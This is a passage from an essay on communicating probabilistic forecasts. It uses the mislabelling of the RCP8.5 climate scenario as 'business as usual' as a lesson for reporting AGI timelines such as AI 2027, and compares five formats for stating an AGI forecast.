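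However, reporting a probability doesn't entirely remove value judgements. Rudner had already answered that settling on a number means accepting that the evidence supports it. Douglas added that scientists make such judgements throughout their work. Her main example was slides from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical. Experts disagreed about which borderline growths were tumours, and the answer affected how dangerous dioxin seemed. AI forecasters face similar choices. Kokotajlo, for example, had to decide how long a task an automated coder must be able to complete. A forecaster who cannot decide between two such assumptions should publish the results of both.

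### A worst case that became "business as usual"

People have presented an extreme climate scenario, RCP8.5, as the expected one. Researchers published it in 2011 as a pathway of very high greenhouse gas emissions for climate models to use. It assumed no climate policy and a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, and was at roughly the 90th percentile even among scenarios without climate policy. Detlef van Vuuren, who helped to develop such scenarios, told McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (*Factcheck*, 2026) that it was a "low-probability, high-risk scenario" and that its developers had always meant it that way.

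The 90th percentile here is a rank among the scenarios that modellers had chosen to write. They did not choose scenarios in proportion to their probability, so the percentile does not mean that there was a 10% chance of emissions at least that high.

Many researchers and journalists nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual", which suggests that it is what will happen if nobody changes course. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) found the label widespread in scientific and popular writing. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. As with the footnote to *AI 2027*, the correct description existed, but many people who repeated the scenario left it out.

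Hausfather and Peters had criticised the label in *Nature* in January 2020. They argued that scientists should stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome, since clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off. They did not want to abandon the worst case altogether, and insisted that climate action was just as urgent without it.

Mann (2020) soon replied in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, making the same accusation against them. He compared Hausfather's estimate of about 3°C of warming under business as usual with the 3–5°C usually cited from earlier projections. Other scientists pointed out that a warmer planet may release more greenhouse gases, so warming could be very high even with lower human emissions. That is a good reason to keep studying extreme warming, but it doesn't justify describing extreme emissions as likely.

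The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but thought the change "not very substantive". He may be right for specialists who know what RCP8.5 assumes, but most other people see little more than the label. Even *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought*, an Inside Climate News report on the controversy, described RCP8.5 as meant to show a "business as usual" world.

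Christopher Schwalm and colleagues made the most direct defence of RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They found that total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the scenario, which was also the best match for current policies up to mid-century. But a close match over the first 15 years is weak evidence that the world will burn five times as much coal by 2100, and annual emissions have since grown more slowly than RCP8.5 assumed. The early predictions in *AI 2027* are an equally weak test of its later ones.

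In 2022 the IPCC agreed with the critics that nobody should present high-end scenarios as typical business as usual, but it concluded that they are useful for exploring high-end risks. In April 2026 Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, published new scenarios without emissions that high, which they now considered implausible.

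The mislabelling exaggerated progress as well as the danger. Current policies are expected to lead to about 1.7°C less warming by 2100 than RCP8.5, so anyone who took RCP8.5 for the expected future might credit technology and policy with the whole difference. Hausfather and colleagues think the real improvement is about 0.7°C.

It also gave opponents a partly valid complaint. In May 2025 a White House executive order accused federal agencies of misusing RCP8.5, and correctly noted that scientists had called it misleading to present the scenario as likely. A year later, President Trump claimed that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney and colleagues explain that the IPCC had not written the scenario or made any such admission, and that a scenario is not a forecast. Anyone who had called RCP8.5 business as usual would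 find it harder to make that last point. But nobody has shown that the label made the attacks more persuasive, and an administration that opposes climate policy would probably have found other targets.

RCP8.5 and *AI 2027* differ in important ways. Kokotajlo's scenario was never a remote worst case, but it has a year in its title, and everyone will know when 2027 is over. RCP8.5 ran to 2100 and had no year in its name. The conditions are more alike, and a journalist can easily leave out either one. RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy, and Lifland and colleagues' latest forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

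The new climate scenarios have plain names such as "high", "medium" and "low". The "high" one is exploratory and assumes a "deep political, technological, and structural deviation from current trends", in a passage quoted by the political scientist Roger Pielke. The developers also warn against treating "medium" as the most likely scenario, according to *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026). They assign no probability to any of the seven scenarios. That may be sensible when the outcome depends on political choices, but without odds to correct them, many readers will still assume that "medium" means "most likely".

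### Five ways to write the same forecast

The invented forecaster from the first section could truthfully say "AGI could arrive by 2027". Here is the same forecast in five more informative formats.

| Format | The forecast | Evidence from lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| A number before a word | "There is a 40% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2027, so it is less likely than not." | Experiments on other subjects |
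| A range of dates with odds | "The chance that AGI will have arrived is 40% by the end of 2027, 73% by the end of 2030 and 90% by the end of 2045." | Experiments on ranges around statistics, but not on dates with odds |
| Several scenarios | "AGI arrives in 2027 in our fast story, 2029 in our middle one and 2038 in our slow one. We put the chance of arrival at 40% by the end of 2027, 33% in 2028–2030, and 27% for later or never." | Recommended, apparently untested |
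| Regular updates | "Two years ago we gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. It did not arrive in 2025 or 2026, and the chance is now 30%." | Recommended, apparently untested |
| A reasonable worst case | "Governments should be ready for AGI by the end of 2026. We put the chance of its arriving by then at 14%." | In government use, apparently untested for AI |

The first format has the best evidence behind it, since the experiments on lava, floods and sea-level rise favoured putting the number first or using it alone. It is also short enough for a headline. But readers can't tell from it whether, in the other 60% of cases, AGI would probably come a year later or probably never come, and a government would prepare quite differently for each.

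A range of dates with odds answers that question and shows that the danger does not end with 2027. But it takes more effort to read, and the experiments that found little or no loss of trust used much narrower ranges.

Writing several scenarios set in different periods keeps the advantages of a story without tying the forecast to one date. But it takes a lot of work, and journalists may still report only the most frightening scenario. The odds also have to be given for the periods rather than the scenarios, because each scenario is far less probable than the period it is set in.

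Regular updates show how a forecaster responds to evidence, but they are easy to misreport. The update in the table looks like a change of mind, although the forecaster has learned only that AGI did not arrive in the first two years. Forecasters can prevent some of this confusion by publishing the same statistic every time and explaining why it changed. The AI Futures Project learned this when journalists compared Kokotajlo's old mode with his new median.

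British officials use a "reasonable worst case" to decide what public services should be able to cope with. It describes a severe version of an emergency but leaves out versions too improbable to plan for. Unlike the other formats, it connects the forecast directly to a decision. The public can still mistake it for a prediction. In 2009 the government told the health service to plan for as many as 65,000 deaths from swine flu, and newspapers reported that the disease could kill that many people, but it killed fewer than 500.

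Calling a date a "worst case" can also make it sound too improbable. The invented forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, which is too likely for a worst case, so the table uses 2026. A speaker who called arrival by 2027 a "worst case" to sound moderate would mislead people by understating its probability, while one who called it "likely" would overstate it.

Forecasters can combine these formats, since different readers want different amounts of detail. For food safety, Hart and colleagues similarly recommend separate guidance for beginners, informed readers and specialists. Some of their advice rests on judgement because evidence was missing. They also call for research into how to communicate subjective probabilities so that the public understands them, and AI forecasters need the same research.

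A forecaster can test a particular headline without waiting for that research. Before publication, the forecaster could show the headline and first paragraph to a few dozen people outside the field and ask what chance they think the author gives to AGI by the end of 2027. If most answer 80% and the author's estimate is 40%, the headline needs to change, even if the footnotes are accurate.
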